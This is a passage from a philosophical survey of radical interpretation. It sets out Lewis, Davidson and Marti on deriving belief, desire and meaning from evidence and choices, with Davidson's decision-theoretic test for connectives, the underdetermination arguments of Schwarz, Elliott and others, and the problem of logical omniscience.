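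Lewis doesn't require the subject to have words for her evidence, which suits a radical interpreter. But he allows for senses that may produce no experience of their own, such as the sense of where one's limbs are. In that case the subject's spontaneous judgements about her limbs have to match, so the interpreter would have to know some of her judgements.

The blog post *Lewis on knowing one's evidence* points out that the definition oddly implies that everyone trivially knows what experiences they are having, because they have those experiences in every uneliminated world. Yet Lewis says elsewhere that experiences are brain states or physical properties of brain states, which people don't normally know much about. In the example, the woman automatically counts as believing that the lines look unequal, even if she has never thought about how they look.

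Lewis tells the interpreter what to put in the evidence function once he knows how things look to the subject and what she remembers, but doesn't explain how he could learn these things. With another human being, the interpreter can often rely on his own experience, since the lines look unequal to him too. This is general knowledge about people, not about her particular beliefs, so it seems fair to let a radical interpreter use it. But it is more than he could learn by looking at her surroundings, and if her senses were very different from his, he would need another way to find out how things look to her.

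### The sincerity problem

An umbrella seller calls "Pui pui", which means that it is raining, to passers-by all day, whatever the weather. An interpreter who takes every call as a sign that she accepts the sentence will conclude that the sentence is true in all three weather worlds, and may take it to mean that if it is raining, there are raindrops on the window. To discount her calls on dry days, he has to know that she wants to sell umbrellas and expects people to buy them when they hear "Pui pui". So he has to know some of her desires and beliefs before he can tell which sentences she accepts.

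Marti acknowledges that recognising acceptance involves assuming that the subject is sincere and understands that she is making an assertion. Davidson's notion of holding a sentence true faces the same problem. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, note that holding true is already a semantic attitude. An interpreter may be able to recognise that someone holds a sentence true without knowing what it means, but not without knowing something about her desires.

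By 1980, Davidson had accepted this criticism. In that year's essay "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action" (reprinted in *Problems of Rationality*), he says that we can have no reason to suppose that someone holds a sentence true without assuming a lot about her intentions, purposes or values.

Davidson also thought an interpreter needs to know more than whether a speaker holds a sentence true. To interpret her sentences about things nobody can observe directly, the interpreter needs to know what she counts as evidence for what, and how strong she takes that evidence to be. For example, if one sentence means that there is a patter on the roof and another that it is raining, becoming more confident of the first should make her more confident of the second. Davidson therefore wanted interpreters to work with degrees of belief.

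Decision theory provides degrees of belief, but it takes meaning for granted. When a subject chooses between options that an experimenter has described, the experimenter assumes that she understands his descriptions as he does. Davidson concluded that the theory of meaning and decision theory each need something from the other, so neither can come first.

### Starting from preferences between sentences

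Davidson's solution was to start from a different attitude, preferring that one sentence be true rather than another. An interpreter might find, for instance, that a woman would prefer "Ling ne ling" to be true rather than "Pui pui", without knowing what either means. Her preference depends on what she takes the sentences to mean, how probable she thinks various outcomes are, and how much she values them. Davidson hoped to work out all three from a large number of such preferences.

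The philosopher Frank Ramsey had already shown how to derive degrees of belief and strengths of desire from a person's choices between gambles. Davidson couldn't use gambles, because an interpreter who doesn't understand a sentence can't tell that it describes one. He turned instead to Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which uses preferences between propositions. Jeffrey needs to know only how the propositions are built up with "not", "and" and "or", so Davidson replaced them with sentences whose meanings the interpreter doesn't yet know. Rabinowicz divides the resulting procedure into three steps:

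1. The interpreter identifies the speaker's truth-functional connectives, words such as "not" and "and" that make the truth of a whole sentence depend only on the truth of its parts.
2. He uses Jeffrey's method to work out how probable and how desirable she finds each sentence.
3. He uses these probabilities, the circumstances and the principle of charity to work out what the sentences mean. Her attitudes to sentences then tell him what she believes and desires.

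The second step relies on a rule that connects probability with desirability. The desirability of a sentence is the average desirability of the different ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If *s* and *t* have no chance of both being true, and some chance that one of them is, then:

> des(*s* or *t*) = *k* · des(*s*) + (1 − *k*) · des(*t*),

where the weight *k* is the probability of *s* divided by the sum of the two probabilities.

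Now let *t* be "not *s*". The sentence "*s* or not *s*" is a tautology, and Jeffrey gives it a desirability of 0, since nobody cares whether a tautology is true. The probabilities of *s* and "not *s*" add up to 1, so *k* is simply prob(*s*), and the rule becomes:

> 0 = prob(*s*) · des(*s*) + (1 − prob(*s*)) · des(not *s*).

Solving for the probability gives:

> prob(*s*) = 1 / (1 − des(*s*)/des(not *s*)).

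Suppose the woman is planning a picnic. For her, rain has a desirability of −3 and no rain has a desirability of 1. Her probability for rain is then 1/(1 + 3), or one in four. If she is indifferent to the weather, the formula gives no answer, and the interpreter has to work out the probability from more complicated sentences.

The interpreter observes only which of two sentences the subject prefers, not the probabilities and desirabilities she assigns to them. To derive these numbers, Davidson relied on a theorem from the work of Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. According to the theorem, if someone's preferences over a sufficiently rich stock of propositions meet certain conditions, there are probabilities and desirabilities that would produce those preferences, and these numbers are unique within certain limits.

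### Looking for "not both"

Davidson tried three ways of identifying the connectives. In a 1978 lecture, he began with "neither … nor", from which all the others can be defined. His test assumed that someone prefers *p* to *q* exactly when she prefers "not *q*" to "not *p*".

This isn't generally true. A woman might prefer "It will be sunny tomorrow" to "My house will not burn down tonight", because she is already practically certain of the second and its truth would hardly improve her prospects. But she would much rather have a cloudy day than a fire.

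Davidson recognised that the principle needed restricting to sentences that are probabilistically independent, so that the truth of one makes no difference to the probability of the other. He hoped to find a way of detecting independence from preferences. Rabinowicz reports a proof by Isaac Levi that Jeffrey's theory doesn't allow this, because sentences that are independent on one assignment of probabilities that fits the preferences will not be independent on infinitely many others. (The restriction seems too weak in any case, since the weather and the fire could be independent.)

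The following year, in Oslo, Davidson tried "either … or, but not both". He assumed that if someone prefers *p* to *q*, then "either *p* or *q*, but not both" can't rank above *p* or below *q*. The Swedish logician Stig Kanger showed him that this was wrong. An example from Rabinowicz, recast as a prize draw, shows why. The woman is equally likely to win nothing, two coins or three coins.

| Sentence | Possible winnings | Average |
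|---|---|---|
| *p*: She wins nothing or three coins | 0 or 3 | 1.5 |
| *q*: She wins nothing or two coins | 0 or 2 | 1 |
| Either *p* or *q*, but not both | 2 or 3 | 2.5 |

If she wins nothing, both *p* and *q* are true, so "either *p* or *q*, but not both" excludes the worst result and ranks above both sentences. Davidson's assumption works only when *p* and *q* can't both be true. Kanger later turned the assumption into a paradox by proving that it conflicts with another seemingly obvious claim, that two states of affairs and their negations can have four different ranks. They have four different ranks in the draw, since "not *p*" is worth 2 coins and "not *q*" is worth 3.

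In 1980, Davidson settled on "not both", which logicians call the *Sheffer stroke*. It too can define all the other connectives. Suppose the woman's language has a word "dak" that joins two sentences. If it means "not both", then "*p* dak *p*" means "not *p*", and "*q* dak (*q* dak *q*)" is a tautology, because *q* and "not *q*" can't both be true.

By Jeffrey's rule, a sentence and its negation can't both be more desirable than a tautology, and they can't both be less desirable. In Rabinowicz's slightly simplified version, Davidson's test checks this for all sentences *p* and *q*:

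- if she prefers *p* to "*q* dak (*q* dak *q*)", she must not prefer "*p* dak *p*" to it as well;
- if she prefers "*q* dak (*q* dak *q*)" to *p*, she must not prefer it to "*p* dak *p*" as well.

### Does the test work?

Rabinowicz shows that some other connectives also pass the test. If "dak" means "if … then", for instance, both "*p* dak *p*" and "*q* dak (*q* dak *q*)" are tautologies, so the woman is indifferent between them and can't fail the test. In 1990 Davidson excluded this case by requiring that there be some *p* and *q* for which she isn't indifferent between "*p* dak *p*" and "*q* dak *q*".

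But "neither … nor" still passes. If "dak" means "neither … nor", then "*q* dak (*q* dak *q*)" is a contradiction, and Jeffrey's theory doesn't rank contradictions, so there is no preference to check. Rabinowicz therefore also requires that the subject find some sentence at least as desirable as one of the form "*q* dak (*q* dak *q*)". With this condition, "not both" is the only truth-functional connective that passes.

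However, "dak" might not be truth-functional. It could mean "it is impossible that both" or "it is improbable that both", and Rabinowicz points out that such connectives can also pass the test. The interpreter could exclude them if he knew which sentences she holds true and which she holds false. When she holds *p* false, she should hold "*p* dak *q*" true if "dak" means "not both", but she needn't if it means "it is impossible that both". But this would be awkward for Davidson because it relies again on the attitude of holding true, which he had found too dependent on knowledge of desires.

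The test may also be circular, because it assumes that the woman's preferences follow Jeffrey's rule, and the interpreter can't check this until he has identified the connectives. Rabinowicz doesn't think this defeats the test. The interpreter can suppose that "dak" means "not both", see whether the rest of her preferences then follow the rule, and try another word if they don't.

He considers the number of sentences a more serious problem. The Bolker–Jeffrey theorem requires a stock of propositions that is both *atomless* and *complete*. A stock of sentences is atomless if every consistent sentence has a stronger one that is also consistent. It is complete if, for any set of sentences, even an infinite one, some single sentence is exactly as strong as all of them together.

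No language can be both complete and atomless. If it has only finitely many sentences that differ in logical strength, some of them must be the strongest consistent ones, so it isn't atomless. If it has infinitely many atomic sentences, suppose we choose either each sentence or its negation. Completeness requires one sentence as strong as all these choices together. That sentence would settle the truth of every other sentence, so no consistent sentence could be stronger, and the language wouldn't be atomless.

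Rabinowicz concludes that Davidson's project is doomed in its original form, though he allows that an approximate version might be good enough. Showing this would require a proof that the theorem still holds approximately for a large but ordinary language. He notes that the theorem needs these requirements to show that suitable probabilities and desirabilities exist, not to show how far they are unique. So an interpreter might still find numbers that fit a particular woman's preferences, but Davidson can't use the theorem to guarantee it.

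The original difficulty about sincerity also returns in a new form, because the interpreter has to find out which of two sentences the woman would rather have true. He could write them on cards and offer to make true whichever one she picks, but she would have to understand the offer and believe him. If he asks her, she may have reasons to hide what she wants. Davidson admits that someone testing the theory would have to devise a method. He thinks we could recognize a bad method because the theory would yield nothing intelligible, and he compares this to physical measurement, where we also have to assume that our procedure for comparing lengths behaves as the theory of length requires.

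That reply is reasonable if there are enough data and only one interpretation makes sense of them. But a woman who consistently misreports her preferences could still produce an intelligible pattern. Rabinowicz calls the viability of the whole project "strongly questionable". In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson dispute the wider argument that decision theory shows radical interpretation is possible.

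### What Marti gives up by starting from acceptance

Marti avoids these complications by leaving desire out. He thinks acceptance has the advantage of abstracting from the subject's motives for speaking. His theorems don't need an unusually rich language, and the interpreter never has to assign numbers.

But Marti's theory explains much less, because it covers only beliefs and meanings. Lewis's theory and Davidson's unified theory also cover desire, and so, apparently, does the work of the philosopher Timothy McCarthy (2002), who lets the interpreter use all of a subject's behaviour. Marti's theory can't explain why the woman at the window wants to know whether it is raining, or why she bothers to say that it is.

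He also gives up degrees of belief. Suppose a woman hears a patter on the roof and raises her probability of rain from 20 to 40 per cent. Davidson's interpreter could use this change as a clue to what her sentences mean. Marti's interpreter would probably notice no change, since the woman is unlikely to accept that it is raining either before or after the patter. A plausibility order can represent her as inferring rain from drops on the window, but not as becoming slightly more confident of it.

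The interpreter also has to make assumptions about what the subject wants, even though the theory leaves desire out. If the umbrella seller calls "Pui pui" on a bright morning but has left her own umbrella at home, the interpreter has good reason to think that she doesn't believe it will rain. To conclude this, he has to assume that she dislikes getting wet. Marti's interpreter has to make judgements like this before he can write down which sentences she accepts.

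## Does the evidence single out one interpretation?

An interpreter may have complete and accurate records of what a subject perceives and which sentences she accepts, and still find that several interpretations fit them equally well. These interpretations can disagree about whether she believes or denies a particular claim.

### The unopened box

Suppose a sealed box sometimes stands on a woman's table. Nobody ever opens it, weighs it or X-rays it. The interpreter lists three worlds:

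- in world *g* the box is on the table and contains gold;
- in world *l* the box is on the table and contains lead;
- in world *n* there is no box on the table.

Her evidence set is {*g*, *l*} when she sees the box and {*n*} when she sees a bare table. She accepts a sentence *p* when she sees the box, but not when the table is bare. At least two interpretations fit this behaviour.

| | She expects gold | She expects lead |
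|---|---|---|
| Her ranking | *g* more plausible than *l* | *l* more plausible than *g* |
| Meaning of *p* | There is gold in the box, {*g*} | There is lead in the box, {*l*} |
| Belief set when she sees the box | {*g*}, so she accepts *p* | {*l*}, so she accepts *p* |
| Belief set when the table is bare | {*n*}, so she does not accept *p* | {*n*}, so she does not accept *p* |

The same thing happens if perception never separates two worlds. The argument for this uses only Marti's definitions, but it is not his. Suppose that every evidence set contains either both worlds *x* and *y* or neither, and that some plausibility order and interpretation function fit what the subject accepts. Now swap *x* and *y*, both in the order and in the proposition each sentence expresses.

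1. The exchange leaves every evidence set as it was, because each contains both worlds or neither.
2. In each situation, her new belief set is therefore her old one with *x* and *y* exchanged.
3. The new meaning of each sentence is also its old meaning with *x* and *y* exchanged.
4. If one set lies within another, it still does after the same exchange in both, and if it didn't before, it doesn't now.
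5. By the acceptance principle, she accepts exactly the same sentences as before.

Recognising her words for "not", "and" and "or" doesn't help, because a sentence that was the negation of another before the exchange is still its negation afterwards.

This is a limited counterexample to determinacy. The interpreter can't swap the two worlds with drops on the window, because when the woman sees that the rain has stopped, her evidence set contains only one of them. He could settle the question of the box the same way, by opening it in front of her. The problem remains for things that nobody is in a position to perceive, such as the colour of most dinosaurs.

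The interpreter might also look at the woman's other sentences. Suppose *p* is "The box contains aur", and she calls a ring "aur" when she can see that it is gold. This suggests that "aur" means gold. The interpreter can use this clue with Davidson's truth theories, which have one rule for each word, but not with Marti's models, which assign propositions only to whole sentences. Even with Davidson's theories, the interpreter needs a reason to reject an awkward rule that also fits the evidence, on which "aur" applies to gold that somebody has seen and to lead that nobody has seen.

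Her choices might help too. If she offers a thousand coins for the box, she presumably thinks it contains gold. But this inference assumes she would rather have gold than lead, so the interpreter also needs to know her desires. Lewis's theory covers desires as well.

### Lewis's theory

Lewis's interpreter knows all the physical facts about Karl, and uses them to find out what evidence Karl's senses have given him and how he has behaved. In 1974, Lewis connected these data to Karl's beliefs and desires with two principles. *Rationalisation* requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, they should make raising it a good idea. *Charity* requires that Karl believe and desire what he ought to. Roughly, some shared way of learning from experience should lead from our evidence to our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to his, and some shared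 set of basic values should lie behind our desires and his. Once the interpreter knows what Karl believes, further principles determine what his sentences mean.

Elliott argues in *Radical Misinterpretation* (2023) that this early paper has misled many readers. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) and later writings, Lewis replaced the two principles with *principles of fit* and *principles of humanity*.

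In Lewis's simplified model, Karl assigns each possible world a probability and a value. When he gets new evidence, he drops the worlds it rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest, which is called *conditionalisation*. Then he does whatever has the highest expected utility. An interpretation fits if Karl's physical states cause him to behave as the model predicts, both on the evidence he has had and on any other evidence he might have had. Elliott's example is a fear of clowns. Karl may never show this fear if the circus never comes to town, but part of having it is that he would run away at the sight of a red nose.

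Lewis also came to think that the interpreter should first find out which inner state typically plays the role of a given belief in human beings, and then check whether Karl is in that state. Karl could therefore believe himself a fool even if nothing in his own behaviour suggests it. Lewis's view therefore differs from *interpretationism*, at least if the interpreter considers only the person himself. Interpretationism holds that to have certain beliefs is to be correctly interpretable as having them. Elliott notes that Lewis rejected that view as a kind of behaviourism.

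The principles of humanity restrict which beliefs and desires a person can have. Lewis gave three kinds of restriction:

- on basic desires, since a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would make no sense to us;
- on which hypotheses someone finds credible before having any evidence;
- on what beliefs and desires can be about, which excludes very artificial contents.

He needed these restrictions because he thought that many different interpretations would fit equally well.

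### Why evidence and choices are not enough

Lewis gave his argument in a very compressed form. Schwarz (2012), in *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content*, reconstructs it using Jeffrey's decision theory. On this theory, the expected utility of an act *A* is the average value of the worlds in which the agent performs it, weighted by their probability given that she does:

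> EU(*A*) = Σ *C*(*w* | *A*) · *V*(*w*),

where *C* gives the probabilities and *V* the values. Schwarz puts worlds into the same group if they agree on every act the agent might perform. The expected utility of each act then depends only on the total probability of each group and the average value within it. As long as these stay the same, the interpreter can redistribute probability and value within a group however he likes, and the agent's choices will not change.

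Schwarz leaves out sensory evidence because the theorems he wants to compare with Lewis's argument also omit it. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, includes it by requiring that the worlds in a group also agree on everything the agent might perceive. New evidence can then only rule out whole groups, so it cannot reveal the redistribution.

Elliott gives numbers for a group of three worlds. Suppose these are the worlds in which a woman buys a sealed box containing lead, silver or gold. Their total probability is 0.6, and the worlds in which she doesn't buy it have a total probability of 0.4. Each cell below gives a world's probability, then its value.

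| Metal in the box | She hopes for gold | She rules out gold | She hopes for lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 0.1, value 3 | 0.3, value 7 | 0.3, value 9 |
| Silver | 0.2, value 6 | 0.3, value 7 | 0.2, value 6 |
| Gold | 0.3, value 9 | 0, value 5 | 0.1, value 3 |
| Average value of buying | 7 | 7 | 7 |

For instance, the average in the column where she hopes for gold is (0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 9) / 0.6 = 7. If not buying the box is worth 5 to her, she buys it on all three interpretations. So her offer of a thousand coins doesn't show that she expects gold, since she may expect lead and prefer it.

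Schwarz applies the same technique to unobserved emeralds. Plausibly, nothing an agent could do settles whether they are green or blue, so each group contains worlds of both kinds. The interpreter can move all of each group's probability to one world where the unobserved emeralds are blue, and give that world the group's average value. The agent then counts as certain that unobserved emeralds are blue, although she makes the same choices as an ordinary person.

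Some underdetermination of this kind is harmless. Robert Stalnaker argued that choices can't show which individuals a person's beliefs are about. Two worlds might differ only in that Alice and Bob have traded places, with every quality and relation the same. Schwarz suggests leaving such differences out of the list of worlds, since it is doubtful that anyone's beliefs distinguish such worlds. But believing that unobserved emeralds are green is plainly different from believing that they are blue.

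The interpreter might try to learn more by looking inside the woman's head. If her beliefs and her values are separate physical states, he could ask how someone would behave who had the beliefs from one column and the values from another. Combining the beliefs of the woman who hopes for gold with the values of the woman who rules it out gives an average of 6, and the reverse combination gives 4.5. These differences might show up in choices. But if he combines the columns for hoping for gold and hoping for lead, he gets 5 either way. The two women are mirror images, like the two interpretations of "aur", and Elliott concludes that the interpreter can't use this method to tell such pairs apart.

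Lewis assumed that basic values never change, which he admitted was a serious oversimplification. If people gradually come to care more about those they believe love them, two interpretations that disagree about whether the woman thinks Karl loves her would predict different choices later on. Elliott doubts that values change systematically enough for these predictions to single out one interpretation.

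Lewis also relied on Jeffrey's theory, although he preferred *causal decision theory*, which evaluates acts by what they would bring about. Schwarz points out that the argument doesn't carry over directly, because on this theory the same probabilities, such as those for the colour of emeralds, affect the expected utility of every act, so an interpreter can't adjust them for each act separately. But he expected that someone could adapt the argument, and Elliott reports that J. Robert G. Williams did so in 2016.

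### Why some theorems seem to say the opposite

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage proved that if someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms, only one assignment of probabilities fits them, and the utilities are unique except for the choice of unit and zero point. If choices reveal preferences, an interpreter could work out a rational person's beliefs and desires from her choices alone.

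Schwarz explains how such a theory would use bets. Suppose the interpreter lets the woman choose between a prize if the box contains gold and the same prize if it contains lead. If she takes the bet on gold, she thinks gold more likely. It doesn't matter which metal she likes, because the prize is the same either way.

These bets avoid Lewis's argument because Savage counts every assignment of outcomes to states of the world as an act that the agent can rank. If bets on the metal count as acts, then some of her possible acts have different outcomes in worlds with gold than in worlds with lead, so the interpreter can't move probability between those worlds. But paying the prize would require opening the box, which nobody ever does. Schwarz considers Savage's notion of an act unrealistic, though he suspects that causal decision theory would need few further constraints for bets to reveal beliefs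 about unobserved emeralds.

Elliott finds a deeper reason why Lewis and Savage don't conflict, which holds however many possible acts the agent has. Savage's theorem requires the agent's complete ranking of her options. Suppose she orders soup from a menu of soup, fish, salad and pie. The interpreter learns that she likes soup best, but not whether she prefers fish to salad. To find out, he needs to know what she would order if the menu offered only fish and salad.

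Lewis's data are about how the subject would behave if her *evidence* were different, and this doesn't determine the rest of her ranking. To find out how she ranks fish against salad, the interpreter would need a case in which all she learns is that she will have one or the other. But sensory evidence consists of particular sights, sounds and smells, and she would also learn other things from these, such as that the fish smells odd.

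Elliott also argues that choices from shorter lists wouldn't reliably reveal her present preferences. If she knew the list was shorter, her beliefs would have changed, and if she didn't, it would be unclear why she chose differently. The change is small with a menu, but Savage's theorem requires her to compare options she would normally never consider. If she came to believe that her only options were to dance like a chicken or sing a rock ballad, she would have to change her mind about a great deal else, so her choice between them would be weak evidence of what she prefers now.

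According to Elliott, Savage showed at most how preferences determine beliefs and desires, but choices don't determine preferences. The underdetermination is even worse than Lewis thought, because it also affects the subject's attitudes to her own acts and evidence.

### A trilemma for interpreters who rely on decision theory

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson dispute the claim that an interpreter could work out what any person believes, desires and means from the physical facts alone. They assume that there is a fact about what their subject, Karla, believes, so the interpreter fails if the physical facts and the rules of interpretation allow a second answer. They examine the existing theorems one by one and argue that each has at least one of three defects: it leaves Karla's beliefs underdetermined, it doesn't apply to ordinary people, or it requires information that the interpreter can't get.

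*Underdetermination* affects Jeffrey's theory, which both Lewis and Davidson used. On this theory, a person's preferences fix how probability and value combine, but not how much each contributes. Schwarz constructs alternative probabilities and values by choosing a suitable number *k*, multiplying the probability of each proposition *X* by 1 + *k* · *V*(*X*), and changing its value from *V*(*X*) to *V*(*X*) · (1 + *k*) / (1 + *k* · *V*(*X*)). The table shows the result for a woman in a prize draw, with *k* = ½.

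| Outcome | If she is a pessimist | If she is an optimist |
|---|---|---|
| She wins a holiday | probability 0.2, value 3 | probability 0.5, value 1.8 |
| She wins a bicycle | probability 0.3, value 1 | probability 0.45, value 1 |
| She wins nothing | probability 0.5, value −1.8 | probability 0.05, value −27 |

The pessimist thinks she will most likely win nothing and wouldn't mind much, while the optimist is nearly certain of winning a prize but would be devastated to lose. Yet they rank all these outcomes, and all combinations of them, in the same order.

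Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that this also undermines Davidson's unified theory, which derives the sentences a speaker holds true from her preferences. If a speaker holds a sentence true when she gives it a probability above 0.9, the optimist holds "I will win a prize" true and the pessimist doesn't. An interpreter applying the principle of charity would then start from different data in the two cases, and could assign different meanings.

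Lewis could reply that he never expected preferences alone to single out one interpretation. The principles of humanity favour beliefs that are reasonable on the subject's evidence. If she has seen a thousand people buy tickets for two prizes, she would be unreasonable to be nearly certain of winning. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that an interpreter can't apply this test without knowing how she understands her evidence and what she believed before she had any.

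The problem with Savage's theory is *inapplicability*. To get a single probability function, he required that for every possible outcome the agent can rank a *constant act*, which produces that outcome whatever the state of the world. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu showed in 2018 that two constant acts are enough. But Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that if Karla thinks a meteorite might soon wipe out humanity, a constant act would need to have the same result whether it does or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. No such act seems possible, and it would be odd if Karla needed a preference about one to have any beliefs at all.

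Elliott's 2021 paper contains a partial reply. Whether constant acts are possible depends on how finely the interpreter distinguishes outcomes, and the interpreter needs to distinguish only those that matter to the agent. Suitable acts might well exist for someone who cared about just two or three things, but Elliott acknowledges that most people care about many more. Lewis's remark that people need only be roughly rational doesn't help much either, because Karla's inability to perform a constant act isn't a lapse of rationality.

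*Inaccessibility* arises when a theorem requires further information about the agent's mind. James Joyce obtained a unique probability function by adding facts about which propositions the agent believes more strongly than others, but those facts are what the interpreter is trying to find out. Richard Bradley added preferences between conditionals. Karla might prefer "If it's chicken, there will be white wine" to "If it's beef, there will be beer". An interpreter can watch her choose between chicken with wine and beef with beer, but it is hard to see what choice would reveal her preference between the two conditionals.

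Hattiangadi and Stefánsson raise a similar worry about options. Karla chooses among the things she thinks she can do, so the interpreter seems to need some of her beliefs before he can make sense of her choices. Elliott replies that on Lewis's theory the interpreter can work out her options, experiences, beliefs and desires together. Behaviour alone would never refute the interpretation that someone is always certain that whatever she does is the only thing she could have done. But an ordinary life gives people no reason to believe this, so the constraints on reasonable belief exclude that interpretation. The interpreter identifies experiences in a similar way. A state that round objects typically cause is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round only if it also leads to the beliefs and behaviour expected of someone who has seen something round.

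This answers the charge of circularity and the objection about the prize draw, since the interpreter no longer has to know the woman's earlier beliefs before he applies the test. But it doesn't show that there is only one solution. Marti's interpreter has fewer unknowns because he takes the subject's perceptual beliefs as given, yet he still can't single out one interpretation in the case of the unopened box. Lewis's interpreter has more unknowns to adjust, so he has more ways to make a deviant interpretation fit and depends heavily on the principles of humanity.

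### Is there anything left to find out?

Suppose two interpretations of the woman with the box satisfy every constraint. Quine would have said there is no fact about which is correct. He held that two translators could write incompatible manuals for the same language that both fit everything its speakers are disposed to say. Since he thought that observable behaviour is all there is to meaning, he concluded that neither translator would be wrong. He took this as a reason to be sceptical of meanings altogether.

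Davidson agreed that there would be no further fact about which interpretation is correct, but considered this harmless. We can give the same temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius without asking which number is the real one. Gross discusses one of Davidson's examples, in which a speaker calls something green when the interpreter expected her to call it blue. She may mean green and be mistaken, or her word "green" may also cover bluish shades, in which case she is right. Davidson thought the two descriptions could be equally good, provided the interpreter adjusts the rest of his theory to match.

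The comparison with temperature fits some cases better than others. Exchanging gold and lead throughout converts one interpretation of the woman with the box into the other, much as a formula converts Fahrenheit into Celsius. But converting a thermometer's reading doesn't change whether it is right, whereas if the box contains gold, the woman is right on one interpretation and wrong on the other. Someone who thinks people are either right or wrong about such things will find it hard to accept that choosing between the interpretations is only a matter of convenience.

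Lepore and Ludwig, in their 2005 book on Davidson, object that the interpreter's evidence can't settle all the facts about meaning. People usually know what they think and mean without observing their own behaviour. An interpreter must therefore allow that the woman can know her thoughts without relying on the evidence he uses. Even if two interpretations fit everything he has observed, one could be right and the other wrong.

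Gross replies that evidence can be sufficient to settle a question without everyone having to use it. Davidson can accept that the woman knows her own mind without consulting the interpreter's evidence. He denies only that her knowledge could conflict with an interpretation that fits all of that evidence, and Gross finds no independent argument that it could. The woman can't settle the matter by stating her belief either, because if she insists, in her own language, that she believes there is gold in the box and not lead, the interpreter can exchange gold and lead when interpreting that sentence too.

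Lepore and Ludwig have another argument, which Gross doesn't try to settle. Suppose that "Alpha is a gavagai" means that Alpha is a rabbit on one theory, and that Alpha is a squirrel on another. The interpreter knows that "rabbit" and "squirrel" differ in meaning in his own language, so he can't consistently accept both theories. Davidson had answered a similar objection from Ian Hacking by saying that the theories describe two different languages, and that the speaker's words can be taken as belonging to either. Lepore and Ludwig reply that the speaker's language would then be identical to two languages that differ from each other. Gross thinks this misses Davidson's point, since on Davidson's view it is also indeterminate which language she speaks.

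Gross defends Davidson against the argument from self-knowledge but has doubts about whether the interpreter's evidence is sufficient. Davidson allowed only evidence that people can observe without instruments. Suppose that on one theory English has a single noun "drink" for all beverages, and on another it also has a second noun "drink" for alcoholic ones. Psychologists could look for patients who had lost one use of the word but kept the other, or measure whether brains respond differently when someone says "I need a drink" and points at the bar. Gross thinks such findings could decide between theories that fit all of Davidson's evidence, though probably not in cases like "green".

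Lewis looked for additional constraints instead, the best known of which is *naturalness*. He thought that some properties mark real similarities between things while others group things arbitrarily, and that, other things being equal, people's thoughts and words are about the more natural properties. The standard example of an unnatural property is *grue*, which roughly applies to things that are either observed and green or unobserved and blue. Lewis held that an interpreter should not attribute to people the expectation that unobserved emeralds are grue.

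This gives the interpreter a reason to reject the awkward rule for "aur". Gold is a natural kind, whereas a category that combines gold somebody has seen with lead nobody has seen is arbitrary, like grue. But naturalness helps only because the woman also uses "aur" for things she can see. If *p* were a single unstructured sentence, gold and lead would be equally natural candidates. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson add that the interpreter can't use naturalness to choose between probability functions, since a probability of 0.2 for winning the holiday is no more natural than one of 0.5.

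Elliott considers naturalness only one of several principles of humanity, and not a particularly essential one. The constraints on reasonable belief can also help choose between interpretations in the box example. If the woman has seen many similar boxes opened and all of them contained gold, it would be reasonable for her to expect gold in this one, which favours the interpretation on which *p* means that the box contains gold.

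Lewis conjectured that the constraints together would leave only as much indeterminacy as there is in people's actual attitudes, such as the confused desires of a compulsive thief. If more remained, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson call it foolhardy to hope, similarly, that someone will discover the "correct" decision theory. Lewis never proved his conjecture, and he only sketched the principles of humanity, so nobody can yet check whether they would leave a single interpretation.

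## Does the method make subjects too rational and too often right?

An interpreter who assumes that a subject is rational and mostly right will have trouble describing someone who isn't. In Marti's models, a subject accepts every logical consequence of what she accepts, which no human does. Davidson concluded that most of anyone's beliefs must be true, but critics doubt that this holds for someone whose perceptions are always wrong.

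### Accepting every consequence

Suppose a woman is about to start a Sudoku, a puzzle in which every row, column and block of nine squares must contain each digit from 1 to 9. She accepts sentences stating the rules and the digits already printed in the grid. The rules can be stated using only "not", "and", "or" and 729 simple sentences such as "The middle square contains a 7", one for each digit in each of the 81 squares. A well-made puzzle has exactly one solution, so the solution follows logically from what she accepts. On Marti's account, she therefore accepts the whole solution before she starts solving the puzzle.

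This follows from the acceptance principle. If she accepts the rules and the printed digits, they are true in every world of her belief set. Whatever follows from them is also true in those worlds, so she accepts that too. This holds however the interpreter arrived at her belief set, so evidence functions and plausibility orders don't help. Splitting worlds doesn't help either, because "not", "and" and "or" keep their classical meanings in every copy. Likewise, someone who accepts a set of axioms must accept every theorem that follows from them by the logic of these three words, however long the proof.

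Marti replies that if a subject breaks the laws of logic systematically, the interpreter has probably misidentified her connectives. Suppose the interpreter thinks that "dak" means "and", but she often accepts "*p* dak *q*" without accepting *q*. He should conclude that "dak" means something else, perhaps "or". To account for a subject who only occasionally overlooks a consequence, Marti says, a theory would need a model of her limited computing power, which he doesn't provide. He adds that such lapses have to be exceptional, because frequent ones would again be evidence against the interpreter's guess.

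Neither reply fits the Sudoku. Hardly anyone sees the solution at once, so the woman's failure to see it isn't exceptional, but it gives the interpreter no reason to doubt that she means "and" by "and". He could test her connectives only on short inferences, such as the step from "*p* and *q*" to *q*, and expect her to miss long ones. He could then keep his guess about "and", but he still couldn't assign her a belief set or describe what she achieves by solving the puzzle. The solution was already true in every world of her belief set, so finding it changes nothing in the model.

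Marti attributes the problem to acceptance rather than belief. His variety requirement concerns only which sentences people accept, so it gives him no direct reason to worry that subjects in his models believe everything their beliefs imply. But he allows that the best solution might also require dropping the assumption that they do. Davidson's principle of coherence requires only minimal consistency, so the objection is a bigger problem for the formal account than for Davidson's.

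### People who reason by another logic

Marti admits that his account is of no use for a subject whose language has no classical connectives, such as an intuitionist or someone who accepts contradictions.

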